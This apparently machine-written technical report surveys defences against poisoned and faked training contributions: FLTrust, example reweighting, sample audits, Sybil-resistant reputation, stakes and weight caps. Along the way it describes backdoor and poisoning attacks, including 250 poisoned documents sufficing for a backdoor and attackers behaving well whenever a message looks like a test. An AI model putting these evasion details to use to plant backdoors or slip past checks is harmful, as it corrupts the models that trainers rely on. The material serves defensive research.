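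Suppose an answer deserves a 6. Seven honest evaluators give it a 6 and three colluding evaluators give it a 9, so the consensus starts at 6.9. The honest scores are 0.9 away from the consensus and the inflated scores are 2.1 away, so both groups gain weight, the honest group slightly faster. If λ is 0.1 and the maximum weight is twice the starting weight, all ten evaluators reach the maximum after about 25 rounds. The weighted average is then an ordinary average again, and the inflated scores have the same effect as at the start.

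A stricter limit would prevent this saturation. With a limit of 1.5 points instead of 5, the colluders in this example would lose weight and the honest evaluators would gain weight. But if seven of the ten evaluators colluded, the consensus would start at 8.1, and the three honest evaluators would lose weight instead. The paper also proposes more robust ways of forming the consensus. A median, for example, would stay at 6 with three colluders but move to 9 with seven.

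### When the crowd is wrong

All of these systems except AutoDFL rely to some extent on agreement with other contributors. Bouchiha and Blanc explicitly define trust as "agreement with robust consensus" rather than performance. Agreement is a good substitute for quality if most contributors are honest and make their mistakes independently, because their errors then differ while their correct answers match.

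Reputation can weaken that protection even before attackers are in the majority. Suppose 45% of contributors are colluding, and after a period of good behaviour each has 1.25 times the weight of an average honest contributor. Together they hold 50.6% of the total weight, which is enough to control a weighted median, whereas with equal weights they would hold only 45%. Once the attackers start to cheat, the honest contributors disagree with the consensus and lose reputation, so the attackers' majority grows with each round.

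Honest contributors can cause a similar problem if their errors aren't independent. If most annotators copied their labels from the same chatbot, they would agree on its mistakes, and a careful annotator who corrected them would lose influence. Goyal and colleagues argue that an expert who spots a flaw others miss will regain influence once later ratings support the expert's view. That is plausible for public notes, which people can reconsider as news spreads. But a hospital with unusual patients may never regain influence this way, because the other hospitals don't see its data.

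Repeating the same comparison can't correct a wrong consensus, because each round measures agreement with that same consensus. The trainer needs evidence that the contributors did not supply, such as the small clean dataset that the FLTrust defence keeps on the server.

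## How much does a small trusted dataset help?

A content signal and a trust signal can agree because both are right or because both are inverted. The trainer can't tell which from the signals alone, but can with a small set of examples known to be clean. If someone determines the true quality of some high-scoring and some low-scoring data, and the high-scoring data is worse, the scores are misleading regardless of the other signal.

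*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) explains why a little clean data can be enough. Suppose half the data is honest and clusters around 10, and an attacker supplies the other half, which looks identical except that it clusters around 50. An algorithm can narrow the answer to two candidates using this data alone, but it can't tell which is genuine. One or two verified examples will then show which is right. In general, the number of verified examples needed to choose among m candidates grows with log m, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 only triples it.

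The final answer can't be better than the best candidate, though. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods produced only rough candidates, so the final answer could be far off even with trusted data.

A trusted dataset can also fix the comparison between q and credentials. If the trainer computes q by comparing contributions with clean data, good data should have a higher q. The sign of the correlation between q and the credentials then shows whether the credentials are inverted, provided the two are independent given quality. This is the author's own inference, and it fails if the clean data is unrepresentative.

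### How FLTrust works

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, introduced the best-known version for federated learning. The server keeps a small clean dataset, typically 100 examples, and repeats these steps in every round:

1. It trains the current model on its own data, which gives a reference update.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between each client's update and the reference. This is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
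3. It sets negative similarities to zero. The result is the client's trust score.
4. It rescales every update to the length of the reference, so that nobody gains influence by sending a huge vector.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score.

This trust score is a content signal, despite its name. The server's own update provides the direction and length for comparison but isn't included in the average.

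Suppose the reference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and four clients send updates:

| Update | Length | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4, 3), honest | 5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) | 45% |
| B (0, 10), honest | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | (0, 5) | 38% |
| C (−30, −40), hostile | 50 | −1.00 | 0 | (−3, −4) | 0% |
| D (24, −7), hostile | 25 | 0.35 | 0.35 | (4.8, −1.4) | 17% |

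A plain average would be (−0.5, −8.5), which points away from the reference. FLTrust gives (2.62, 3.02). C has no effect, but D, whose update partly agrees with the reference, still has a sixth of the influence. Without D, the result would be (2.18, 3.91).

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, when 20% of clients are hostile.

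| Method | No attack | Attack designed for Krum | Attack designed for medians and trimmed means | Attack designed for FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 16% | 24% | 81% | 90% |
| Krum | 54% | 90% | 51% | 58% |
| Median | 25% | 64% | 75% | 82% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 18% | 20% | 20% |

Under the attack designed to defeat it, FLTrust also stayed close to the accuracy of unattacked averaging with 40% to 60% of clients hostile, depending on the dataset. Krum and the median can't be expected to work when most clients are hostile.

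The accompanying proof covers any number of hostile clients, but it assumes that the loss function has a single lowest point, which isn't true of neural networks, and that the reference data comes from the same distribution as the clients' data. The bound on the error also grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of parameters to reference examples. With 100 examples and a network of many thousands of parameters, it allows a very large error.

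### Reweighting examples in central training

When the trainer holds all the data, it can apply the same idea to individual examples. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) estimate at every training step how giving each example slightly more weight would change the model's error on a clean validation set. Examples that would reduce the error get a weight proportional to the reduction, and the rest get zero. The method then rescales the weights to sum to one and updates the model. This takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

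The estimated reduction is roughly the dot product of the example's gradient and the clean set's gradient. Unlike cosine similarity, a dot product depends on the gradients' lengths. If the four updates above were gradients of single examples, D would get 41% of the weight, more than either honest update. This is less of a danger in central training, where the trainer computes the gradients and an attacker can't simply send a longer one.

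In one test on CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues changed 40% of the labels to a single "background" class. Ordinary training reached 59.5% accuracy, and reweighting with ten clean images per class reached 86.7%. Most of that gain came from the clean images themselves, because ordinary training that stopped early and then continued on the same 100 images reached 85.2%. When the false labels were spread evenly over the classes, random weights did almost as well as learned ones (86.1% against 86.9%), although the learned weights led more clearly on a harder dataset with 100 classes.

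Reducing the clean set to 15 images in total lowered performance by only about two percentage points, and increasing it beyond 100 brought no further improvement.

A clean set can lose its usefulness during training. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed this kind of reweighting for very wide networks. Early in training, the weights of mislabelled examples fall to zero and stay there. But once the model fits the clean examples well, they produce almost no gradient to compare the other examples with, and mislabelled examples can regain weight. In an experiment with handwritten digits, they regained it slowly and only slightly. An attacker's data might benefit from this more than random errors do, but neither paper tested that.

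### What the 2026 tests found

Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, tested FLTrust in a setting where trusted data is easy to obtain. A provider first trained a model centrally to recognise ten kinds of sketch, then let ten clients fine-tune its last layer. The provider kept 1,000 of its own sketches as the reference set. Hostile clients added a trigger to some of their sketches and labelled them as doughnuts. The table shows the results after 50 rounds.

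| Hostile clients | Average trust, honest | Average trust, hostile | Hostile share of influence, averaging | Hostile share of influence, FLTrust | Backdoor success, averaging | Backdoor success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.39 | 0.19 | 9.8% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.22 | 34.3% | 18.2% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.16 | 50.1% | 26.6% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 100% | – | 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

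In the attacked runs, both in this set and in a parallel set with flipped labels, honest clients had average trust scores of 0.38 to 0.43 and hostile clients 0.16 to 0.29. FLTrust never gave any client a score of zero. Most of a hostile client's data was clean, so most of its update agreed with the reference. The defence therefore reduced the attackers' influence without excluding them, and with half the clients hostile, the backdoor was still slowly getting stronger when training ended. When every client was hostile, FLTrust could only redistribute influence among attackers.

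The honest clients' scores of about 0.4 also look low. The clients held the sketches that were hardest for the starting model, so their updates probably differed from the server's for legitimate reasons. The gap between honest and hostile clients was large enough to tell them apart in these experiments, but these were single runs on an easy task.

Other tests give a rough idea of how much trusted data is enough. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) tested a defence with trusted sets of 100 to 2,000 images while 60% of clients flipped labels, and the best accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across those sizes. The paper gives that accuracy as about 84% in one passage and 89% to 91% in another. Both figures are far higher than the accuracy from training on the trusted set alone, which was at most 29% with 100 images and 61% with 1,500.

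Ten trusted examples may be too few. In *FoggyTrust*, Rassou and Gonzalez (2026) divided 100 clients into ten groups and ran FLTrust separately in each. With no attackers, the model recognized handwritten digits with 96.3% accuracy when each group had 100 reference images, but only 78.8% when each had ten.

Small groups seemed to make label flipping harder to catch, though the evidence is weak. On CIFAR-10, the grouped version was 50.0% accurate under label flipping, compared with 52.8% for ordinary FLTrust, but it did much better under the two attacks designed for Krum and for trimmed means. Rassou and Gonzalez explain that false labels produce plausible, mutually consistent updates, and that a group of ten leaves less room for error than a pool of 100. Chance can also concentrate attackers in one group. If 20 hostile clients were spread at random over ten groups of ten, at least one group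 would be at least half hostile about 24% of the time, by the author's calculation.

More worryingly, Rassou and Gonzalez couldn't reproduce FLTrust's original accuracy on CIFAR-10, although they built on code published by one of its designers. Their model was 53% accurate without an attack and 33% under the attack on trimmed means, while Cao and colleagues had reported 82% and 80%. Rassou and Gonzalez suspect that the original experiments used an undisclosed starting point or preprocessing step. Until somebody explains the difference, the CIFAR-10 figures in the earlier table should carry less weight than the results on simpler datasets.

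### When the trusted data is unrepresentative

FLTrust penalises any update that differs from the reference, whether the client is hostile or just unusual. Cao and colleagues tested the effect of a skewed reference set by drawing a growing share of its 100 examples from one class. On handwritten digits with similar data across clients, drawing 60% of the examples from one class gave an error rate of 5% without an attack, close to the usual 4%. Under the attack designed for Krum, the error rate was 89%, so tests without an attack would have revealed almost none of the problem.

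Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, repeated the test on a dataset of purchases, using their own attack and 20% hostile clients:

| Share of reference set from one class | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy lost to the attack (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73.9% | 8.8 |
| 30% | 71.5% | 10.0 |
| 50% | 68.5% | 10.3 |
| 70% | 61.9% | 14.8 |
| 90% | 60.2% | 17.1 |

Accuracy under attack fell from about 65% to 43% as the reference set became more lopsided. Mouri and colleagues still found FLTrust the most consistent of the defences they tried, and they recommend it to anyone who can collect a suitable set.

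Natural variation can cause the same problem. Rassou and Gonzalez also used wildlife photographs from a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland. Under attack, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 43.0%, and plain averaging with no defence did better than both FLTrust and their grouped version.

Whether a server can get suitable data depends on the application. *FL-OA* (2026) considers the need for a clean set an obstacle to practical use, and Mouri and colleagues object that holding client data on the server defeats the purpose of federated learning. But the data needn't come from clients. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its phone keyboard to create a reference set. Public data may also work. Jia and colleagues used a public validation set to compute reputations and reached 72.6% accuracy with 20% of clients hostile, compared with 73.1% for FLTrust with a private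 set.

Picking the clean set out of the suspect data is riskier. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) found that many defences are sensitive to a few poisoned examples in their supposedly clean set. It also found that neither human inspection nor existing automated methods were accurate enough to keep those examples out. The paper's own tool was more accurate, but could confidently pick out only about 5% of a dataset.

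### Auditing the scores directly

A trainer who wants to know whether credentials deserve any weight can skip the reference update and inspect the data. The trainer draws random samples from the high-score group and the low-score group, has someone establish which examples are bad, and compares the two shares. The calculations here are the author's own and use a standard approximation. If the true bad shares are p₁ and p₂, the number of examples to inspect in each group is about

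**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

The constant 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and 5% significance, meaning that an audit of this size has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists and a 5% chance of finding one if it doesn't. For shares of 20% and 35%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3875 / 0.0225, or about 135.

| Bad share, low scores | Bad share, high scores | Inspections per group |
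|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 20 |
| 20% | 35% | 135 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 700 |

A small audit is enough to discover severe inversion. Subtle inversion takes a larger audit to find, but it also does less damage. In the last row, which uses the rates from Edelman's study of privacy seals, an audit would have had to cover about three-quarters of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal.

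The high-score group should be the data that the weighting will favour. For example, if the trainer plans to keep the top 30%, the audit should sample from that 30%.

The formula also assumes that the inspected examples are independent, which they aren't if many come from one contributor. If each contributor's data is either all good or all bad, the 135 examples inspected per group must come from 135 different contributors. Inspecting ten examples from each of 14 contributors would take about as much work and provide about a tenth of the information.

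### What an audit can miss

An audit can measure common problems but miss a backdoor, which may be very rare. Suppose an attacker has placed 250 poisoned documents, the number that worked in Souly and colleagues' experiments, in a collection of ten million. A random sample of 700 documents has less than a 2% chance of containing any of them. For a 95% chance, an inspector would have to check about 120,000 documents, and would still have to notice the trigger.

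Inspectors may also fail to recognise some bad examples. If they miss half of them in both groups, shares of 20% and 35% look like 10% and 17.5%, and the necessary sample grows from 135 to about 330 per group. Uneven mistakes are worse because they can reverse the comparison. Suppose inspectors catch every bad example from crude, low-scoring attackers but only a third of those from skilled, high-scoring ones. The low-score group then appears to be 20% bad and the high-score group 12% bad, so the trainer would trust the credentials when they should be rejected. A larger sample would only make the trainer more confident in the wrong answer. Reproducing a measurement or getting a second laboratory result would help more than inspecting additional examples.

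Finally, an audit only covers the data as it was when the audit took place. A contributor can pass and then start cheating, sell the account or let a web domain expire. FLTrust is less exposed to this because the server checks every update in every round, whatever the client did before. A trainer who relies on audits has to repeat them on new data, at times and on samples that contributors can't predict.

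## Can faking be made unprofitable, or its damage capped?

A defence can also work against undetected fakes. The trainer can make faking a high score unprofitable, as in the theory of costly signals, or limit the harm that anyone with a high score can do. Both approaches are harder if attackers can create new identities for free.

### What free identities rule out

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur asked whether members of a network can tell that two strangers are different parties when no trusted authority vouches for them. A member can test strangers by giving each one a task that uses most of a computer's capacity, such as a puzzle with a time limit. But someone with 50 times the computing power needed for one task can still pass as 50 people. The member also has to test everyone at once, or an attacker can reuse one computer to pass under any number of names, one after another.

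Members could instead accept a stranger if enough existing members vouch for them. If ten members are enough, an attacker with ten accepted identities can admit any number of others. If members run their tests at different times, even an attacker with one ordinary computer can create 100 identities in a network of 1,000 honest members by showing a different name to each group of ten, which then vouches for it. Douceur concludes that large networks need an authority, although it may be implicit, such as the body that allocates internet addresses.

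A trainer can sometimes act as that authority, and a network of hospitals probably knows its members already, but nobody acts as one for text from the open web.

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, meaning that an attacker can always gain from extra identities. A reputation function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of who endorses whom, so that renaming the participants changes nothing. The basic form of PageRank, which ranks web pages by their incoming links, is symmetric. An attacker can build a copy of the whole network out of fake identities, and a symmetric function then has to give the copy of the most trusted participant the same score as the original. Some functions that measure trust outward from participants the operator already trusts avoid this problem. As with trusted reference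 data, the operator has to start from something the attacker didn't supply.

Free identities also make whitewashing easy, so cheats are hard to punish. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled this as a repeated game between randomly matched pairs. If both cooperate, each earns 1, and if both cheat, each earns 0. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. When names are permanent, participants can punish whoever cheated last, and everyone cooperates. When names are free, a cheat can earn the 2 and then escape punishment by changing names.

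Cooperation can survive if newcomers cooperate even while established members cheat them. Cheating still brings an extra 1, but a cheat who returns under a new name then gets −1 instead of 1 from the next established member. Honest newcomers lose the same amount, and each pairing of a newcomer with an established member earns 1 in total instead of 2. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with a few malicious or error-prone members, no equilibrium achieves significantly more cooperation than this one. So when identities are free, a better scoring rule can't remove the loss caused by distrust of newcomers.

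ANML's suggested values don't impose these dues, because they give a new contributor a higher rating than one with a history of low-quality data. Anyone with a bad record would gain by opening a new account, unless that were expensive. Friedman and Resnick discuss entry fees, which let members trust newcomers but exclude people who can't afford them. They also propose anonymous certificates that each person can obtain only once for a given community. Contributors could then keep their names private but not shed their records, though someone would have to issue the certificates and check that nobody gets two.

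### Influence that contributors have to earn

If an operator can limit the number of identities, it can also limit the total damage without finding the attackers. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), describe a way to do this for systems that predict how much a user will like an item from other people's ratings. Their algorithm, the influence limiter, works as follows:

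1. It records how far each rating moves the prediction.
2. When the user later rates the item, it checks whether that movement made the prediction better or worse, and by how much.
3. It limits the rater's influence on the next item so that the greatest possible harm is no more than the good the rater has done so far, plus a small allowance of c/n.

Here c is the total damage the operator will tolerate, and n is the number of fake identities the system has to withstand. If c is 1 and n is 1,000, each new account can do at most 0.001 of damage. An attacker can gain more influence by rating honestly and then use it for dishonest ratings, but the account's net damage never exceeds 0.001, so 1,000 accounts can do at most 1 in total. This limit holds even if most raters are dishonest. Raters also gain the most influence by rating honestly.

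Capping the damage means losing information from honest raters who haven't yet earned much influence. Resnick and Sami prove that the loss per honest rater grows at most with the logarithm of n/c. In a simplified example where every good rating doubles a rater's credit, someone who starts at 0.001 needs ten good ratings to reach 1, and someone who starts at 0.000001 needs 20. The lower starting credit lets the system withstand a thousand times as many fake accounts but only doubles the number of good ratings an honest rater needs.

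Resnick and Sami prove that any system with the same guarantee must sometimes discard a similar amount of information, because an honest, well-informed rater looks like a random guesser until enough ratings have accumulated. If the number of fake identities is unlimited, a robust system must discard everything honest raters say.

The method would be harder to use in training. A recommender can check its prediction against the user's own rating, but a trainer might need trusted reference data to find out whether a contribution helped. The guarantee also covers only a rating's immediate effect, not how it may distort later predictions. And it limits only net damage, so a contributor who has improved a thousand predictions may spoil many others. That may be acceptable for film recommendations, but in training an attacker could use good data to gain the influence needed to plant a backdoor, which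 may cause harm that no amount of earlier good data makes up for.

Christiano (2016), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, proved a broader guarantee for communities whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. It compares the honest members' total payoff with what they would have earned by dealing only with each other from the start. With N members, T possible interactions and payoffs between −ρ and ρ, the expected shortfall is at most proportional to

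**ρ × (N × T²)^(1/3).**

If each member has k interactions on average, the shortfall is ρk^(2/3) per member, however large the community is. The loss per interaction therefore halves when members have eight times as many interactions on average. The protocol starts by letting every pair interact and gradually learns which pairs to separate. Honest members lose something to each dishonest one before that happens, and Christiano proves that some such loss is unavoidable. The guarantee holds even if most members are dishonest and coordinate their attacks, and even if members can't tell whether a single bad outcome was bad luck or cheating.

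Christiano also covers the case of users who choose among resources such as films or restaurants, which is closer to a trainer choosing among data sources. The protocol needs verifiable identities because an attacker who used a new identity for every interaction would make N as large as T. The bound would then be proportional to ρT, which is about as much as the honest members could possibly lose. The limit applies to each identity, so it protects a trainer only if identities are scarce. Christiano also assumes that honest members follow the protocol, although doing so might not be in their interest.

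### Making attackers fake every signal

How hard it is to fake a reputation also depends on how a system combines its signals. In *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost (2026) proposes using a contributor's lowest signal instead of the average. The idea comes from treating infections with several drugs at once, where a microbe that resists one drug still dies from the others.

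The next table compares the two rules and multiplication for invented contributors. The attacker starts with 0.2 on everything, then buys a verification badge and endorsements.

| Contributor | Verification | Endorsements | Track record | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established, honest | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.216 | 0.6 |
| Newcomer, honest | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.189 | 0.3 |
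| Attacker before faking | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| Attacker after faking | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.162 | 0.2 |

With the average, the attacker scores higher than both honest contributors. With the minimum, faking two high signals gains the attacker nothing unless they also acquire a track record, but the honest newcomer gets only half the established contributor's score. Multiplication, which ANML uses in its simplest form, keeps the attacker below the honest contributors, though faking still raises the attacker's weight twentyfold.

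Prost's main theorem assumes that each unit of a faking method changes each signal by a fixed amount and has a fixed cost. If some mix of methods raises every signal by more than it costs, the attacker can increase their profit without limit by using more of that mix. If no such mix exists, the profit can't exceed the gap between the attacker's highest and lowest signals before faking. An attacker whose signals were 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3 before faking could therefore gain at most 0.5, and the attacker in the table, whose signals all started equal, could gain nothing.

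With a weighted average, faking is either unprofitable or profitable without limit. To choose safe weights, the designer must know what each faking method costs and how it affects each signal. The bound from using the minimum holds without this knowledge, but the minimum doesn't help if attackers can cheaply raise every signal. Prost therefore recommends signals that depend on different resources, and lists identities, human time, reputation at risk, consistent behaviour over a long period, and support from separate communities. Two scores that both count likes offer little more protection than one, because a single farm of fake accounts raises both.

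Scoring contributors by their lowest signal wouldn't have prevented the harm in ANML's gaming scenario, where the successful attackers had faked both verification and reputation. In the earlier comparison of three invented contributors, it would rank the faker, whose lowest signal was 0.50, above the honest contributor with weaker credentials, whose lowest was 0.40. Multiplication also ranked the faker higher. Buying an established account could defeat this method too, because the buyer gets the verification, endorsements and track record together. Prost expects a sudden change in the account's behaviour to expose some buyers.

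Prost has designed a scientific publishing network on these principles, called MagMell, but has not built it. Its algorithm ranks authors by the recognition their papers receive, and lowers an author's rank if any of several checks looks abnormal, such as the check on how trustworthy the people citing them are. In simulations, a newcomer with one strong paper who added 400 citations from fake identities rose 42 percentage points in the ranking under the average and fell 62 points under the minimum. A smaller attack, publishing five machine-generated papers, still raised an author's rank by 1 to 3 points under the minimum, because the check has to allow for honest authors with a few uncited papers.

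Resistance to attack came at the expense of accuracy for honest authors:

| How strongly recognition reflects quality | Correlation of rank and quality, average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Moderately | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Strongly | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The loss was largest where the recognition signal was weakest, since taking the minimum discards the other signals' information about quality. Honest authors with unusual habits, such as very fast reading or mostly local audiences, also lost enough rank to need a human review 2.7 times as often as typical ones. The geometric mean, which ranks contributors in the same order as multiplication, may be a reasonable compromise. It reached a correlation of 0.57 in the moderate case, and every attack tested lowered the attacker's rank. Prost doesn't claim that the minimum is better, because none of the simulated attackers looked for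 the best mix of methods.

The checks also have to work against large groups. In another simulation, 5% of authors formed a coalition whose members always cited one another. When the checks flagged only the most extreme 2% of authors, the coalition ended up 34 rank points above honest authors of similar quality, because its members made each other look normal. With a fixed limit on how many citations an author could return, the coalition ended up 27 points below those honest authors.

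### Penalties, delays and stakes

A system can also make faking less profitable by taking reputation away faster than it gives it. Suppose an accepted contribution adds 1 point and a rejected one subtracts 10. If the filter catches every bad contribution, an attacker who cheats more than one time in eleven loses reputation on average. Under FLARE's milder penalties, the limit was one round in four. The best mechanism that Ye and Steinhardt tested uses escalating penalties. It removed good agents half as often as the simplest rule while removing bad agents at the same rate, though no mechanism was best in every setting.

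The more often the filter rejects honest updates, the smaller the penalty has to be. In Bouchiha and Blanc's tests on traffic signs, R2CFL rejected 22.9% of honest updates under the backdoor attacks. By this report's calculation, a penalty more than about 3.4 times the reward (0.771 / 0.229) would lower honest workers' reputations over time. A harsh penalty therefore requires an accurate filter, but reputation would add less if the filter were already very accurate.

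When trust is granted slowly, an attacker needs more work to build up a good record before attacking. *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example in federated learning. The server sends each client a slightly altered version of that client's last update, presented as the combined update from all clients, and checks for an erratic response. Each client's trust score starts at 1 and falls after each suspicious response, and the server excludes the client when the score reaches zero. The score rises only after a run of good rounds, for example ten in a row.

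Yan and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew the honest updates and behaved well whenever a message looked like a test. With ten tests during training, a number they elsewhere call sufficient in most cases, the model's accuracy on handwritten characters fell from 82% to 35%. With 200 tests, accuracy was 80%. Against one backdoor attack, RECESS had no effect until they replaced its trust-weighted average with a median.

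They didn't measure what happens when attackers first behave well to earn trust. They argue such attacks would be impractical, partly because real clients often take part only once. That is also a problem for delayed trust, since a client who takes part only once can never earn it.

Recency weighting limits how much reputation a contributor can build up. MagMell would multiply the weight of old evidence by 0.99 each week, which halves it in about 69 weeks. A contributor who did one good thing a week would never have a record worth more than 100 recent good deeds, which is enough to cover 50 false reports by the earlier calculation with Ye and Steinhardt's formula. With a factor of 0.9, the limit would be ten good deeds, enough for five false reports. However, faster forgetting also erases bad records sooner and leaves less evidence for telling honest contributors apart.

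Stakes make the price of cheating explicit, because a contributor puts up money or reputation and loses it if a later check finds bad data. Let g be what an attacker gains from an undetected fake, d the chance of detection and S the stake. By the author's own calculation, which ignores attitudes to risk, cheating doesn't pay if

**S > g × (1 − d) / d.**

To make faking unprofitable, the stake a contributor loses when caught has to exceed the gain from faking if checks catch half of all fakes, and nine times the gain if they catch one in ten. Honest contributors must be able to put up that much too, and they will sometimes lose it by mistake. An attacker who wants a backdoor in a bank's login system may gain far more than any contributor could reasonably stake.

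In Prost's simulations, members of the coalition staked reputation on one another's papers, but too few outsiders read the papers to settle most of these stakes. As a result, 95% came back without gain or loss, and members lost on average only 0.3% of what they staked. Few people read the bad papers that honest critics criticised, so 98% of the critics' stakes also came back unresolved, and the critics earned nothing for being right.

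### Capping the weights

A trainer who can't judge the scores, or raise the price of faking them, can still limit how much they matter. Suppose no example's weight may exceed R times another's. The following bounds are the author's own calculation. With b again the share of bad data, and B and G the average weights of bad and good examples, effective contamination under weighted sampling is

**bB / (bB + (1 − b)G).**

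The cap keeps B/G between 1/R and R. Contamination is lowest if every good example has R times the weight of every bad one, and highest if it is the other way round:

**b / (b + R(1 − b)) ≤ effective contamination ≤ Rb / (Rb + 1 − b)**

With 30% bad data, the limits are as follows.

| Largest allowed ratio R | Lowest possible contamination | Highest possible contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 30.0% | 30.0% |
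| 1.25 | 25.5% | 34.9% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 46.2% |
| 2.72 (ANML's softmax blend) | 13.6% | 53.8% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 81.1% |

These limits hold however the attacker obtained the scores and whether or not anyone notices. But the cap also limits the benefit of good scores. At a ratio of 2, perfect scores would remove 12.4 percentage points of contamination, and perfectly inverted scores would add 16.2. If those were the only two possibilities, a trainer would need to be at least 57% confident that the scores were right for weighting to reduce contamination on average. At a ratio of 10, that threshold rises to 66%. A cap near 1 is therefore sensible when nobody has checked the scores, and the trainer can relax it if high-scoring data keeps proving better in audits.

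A simple way to apply the cap is to give an example with a score s between 0 and 1 a weight of 1 + (R − 1)s. In the earlier case, where all 30 bad examples had a faked score of 0.6 and honest ones scored 0.3, sampling by the raw scores raised contamination from 30% to 46%. With R = 1.25, the bad examples would have a weight of 1.15 and the honest ones 1.075, and contamination would be 31.4%.

The cap on damage doesn't hold under weighted selection, because examples that the trainer drops have zero weight. The trainer can still limit the damage by dropping fewer examples. If 30% of the original data is contaminated, keeping 90% of the data holds contamination between 22.2% and 33.3%, while keeping 70% allows anything from zero to 42.9%.

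The formula takes the share of bad data as fixed, but an attacker can increase it by submitting more, so the cap has to apply to each party's total influence and not just to each account or example. Suppose ten honest contributors have a weight of 1 each, and no account may have more than 2. An attacker can get 17% of the total weight with one account and 67% with ten. If the operator can tell that one party controls all ten accounts and caps them together, the share stays at 17%. Telling parties apart is Douceur's problem again, and it requires some authority or scarce resource.

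A cap on how much each party can supply also limits how much data the trainer can use from large honest contributors. The cap may be worth that loss where backdoors are the main concern, because the number of poisoned documents often matters more than their share of the training data. If no party could supply more than 50 documents, an attacker who needed 250 would have to control at least five parties.

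### What honest newcomers pay

Most of these defences give newcomers little influence, because an honest newcomer and a new fake account look the same. MagMell places a new identity at about the 27th percentile of authors, which is still high enough that 23% of honest authors would improve their rank by abandoning their account and starting again. A lower starting rank would give fewer authors a reason to restart, but it would hold back every honest newcomer.

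In Prost's simulation, excellent newcomers needed about 14 weeks to reach the middle of the ranking, while researchers whose good work went unrecognised for the first year took 71. When the system reserved a tenth of readers' attention for the least-read papers, the chance that an average newcomer's paper got at least five readers within eight weeks rose from 5% to 51%. But this didn't help the late-recognised researchers rise any sooner, because the ranking was based on recognition they hadn't yet received.

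Zahn and colleagues propose a reputation floor for a contributor's first ten contributions, so that newcomers aren't shut out before they have a record. They haven't tested it. A floor high enough to get newcomers' data past the selection cut-off would let in attackers' data too. If each contribution were one document, an attacker could place 250 poisoned documents by opening 25 accounts and abandoning each after its tenth contribution.

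A trainer could instead give all newcomers together a fixed share of the training weight, say 10%. This is the author's own suggestion and is also untested. Until some of an attacker's accounts earned a reputation, they could hold at most 10% of the weight, however many there were. But they could still crowd out the honest newcomers. If 50 honest newcomers shared the pool equally with 950 fake ones, the honest ones would together have only 0.5% of the training weight.
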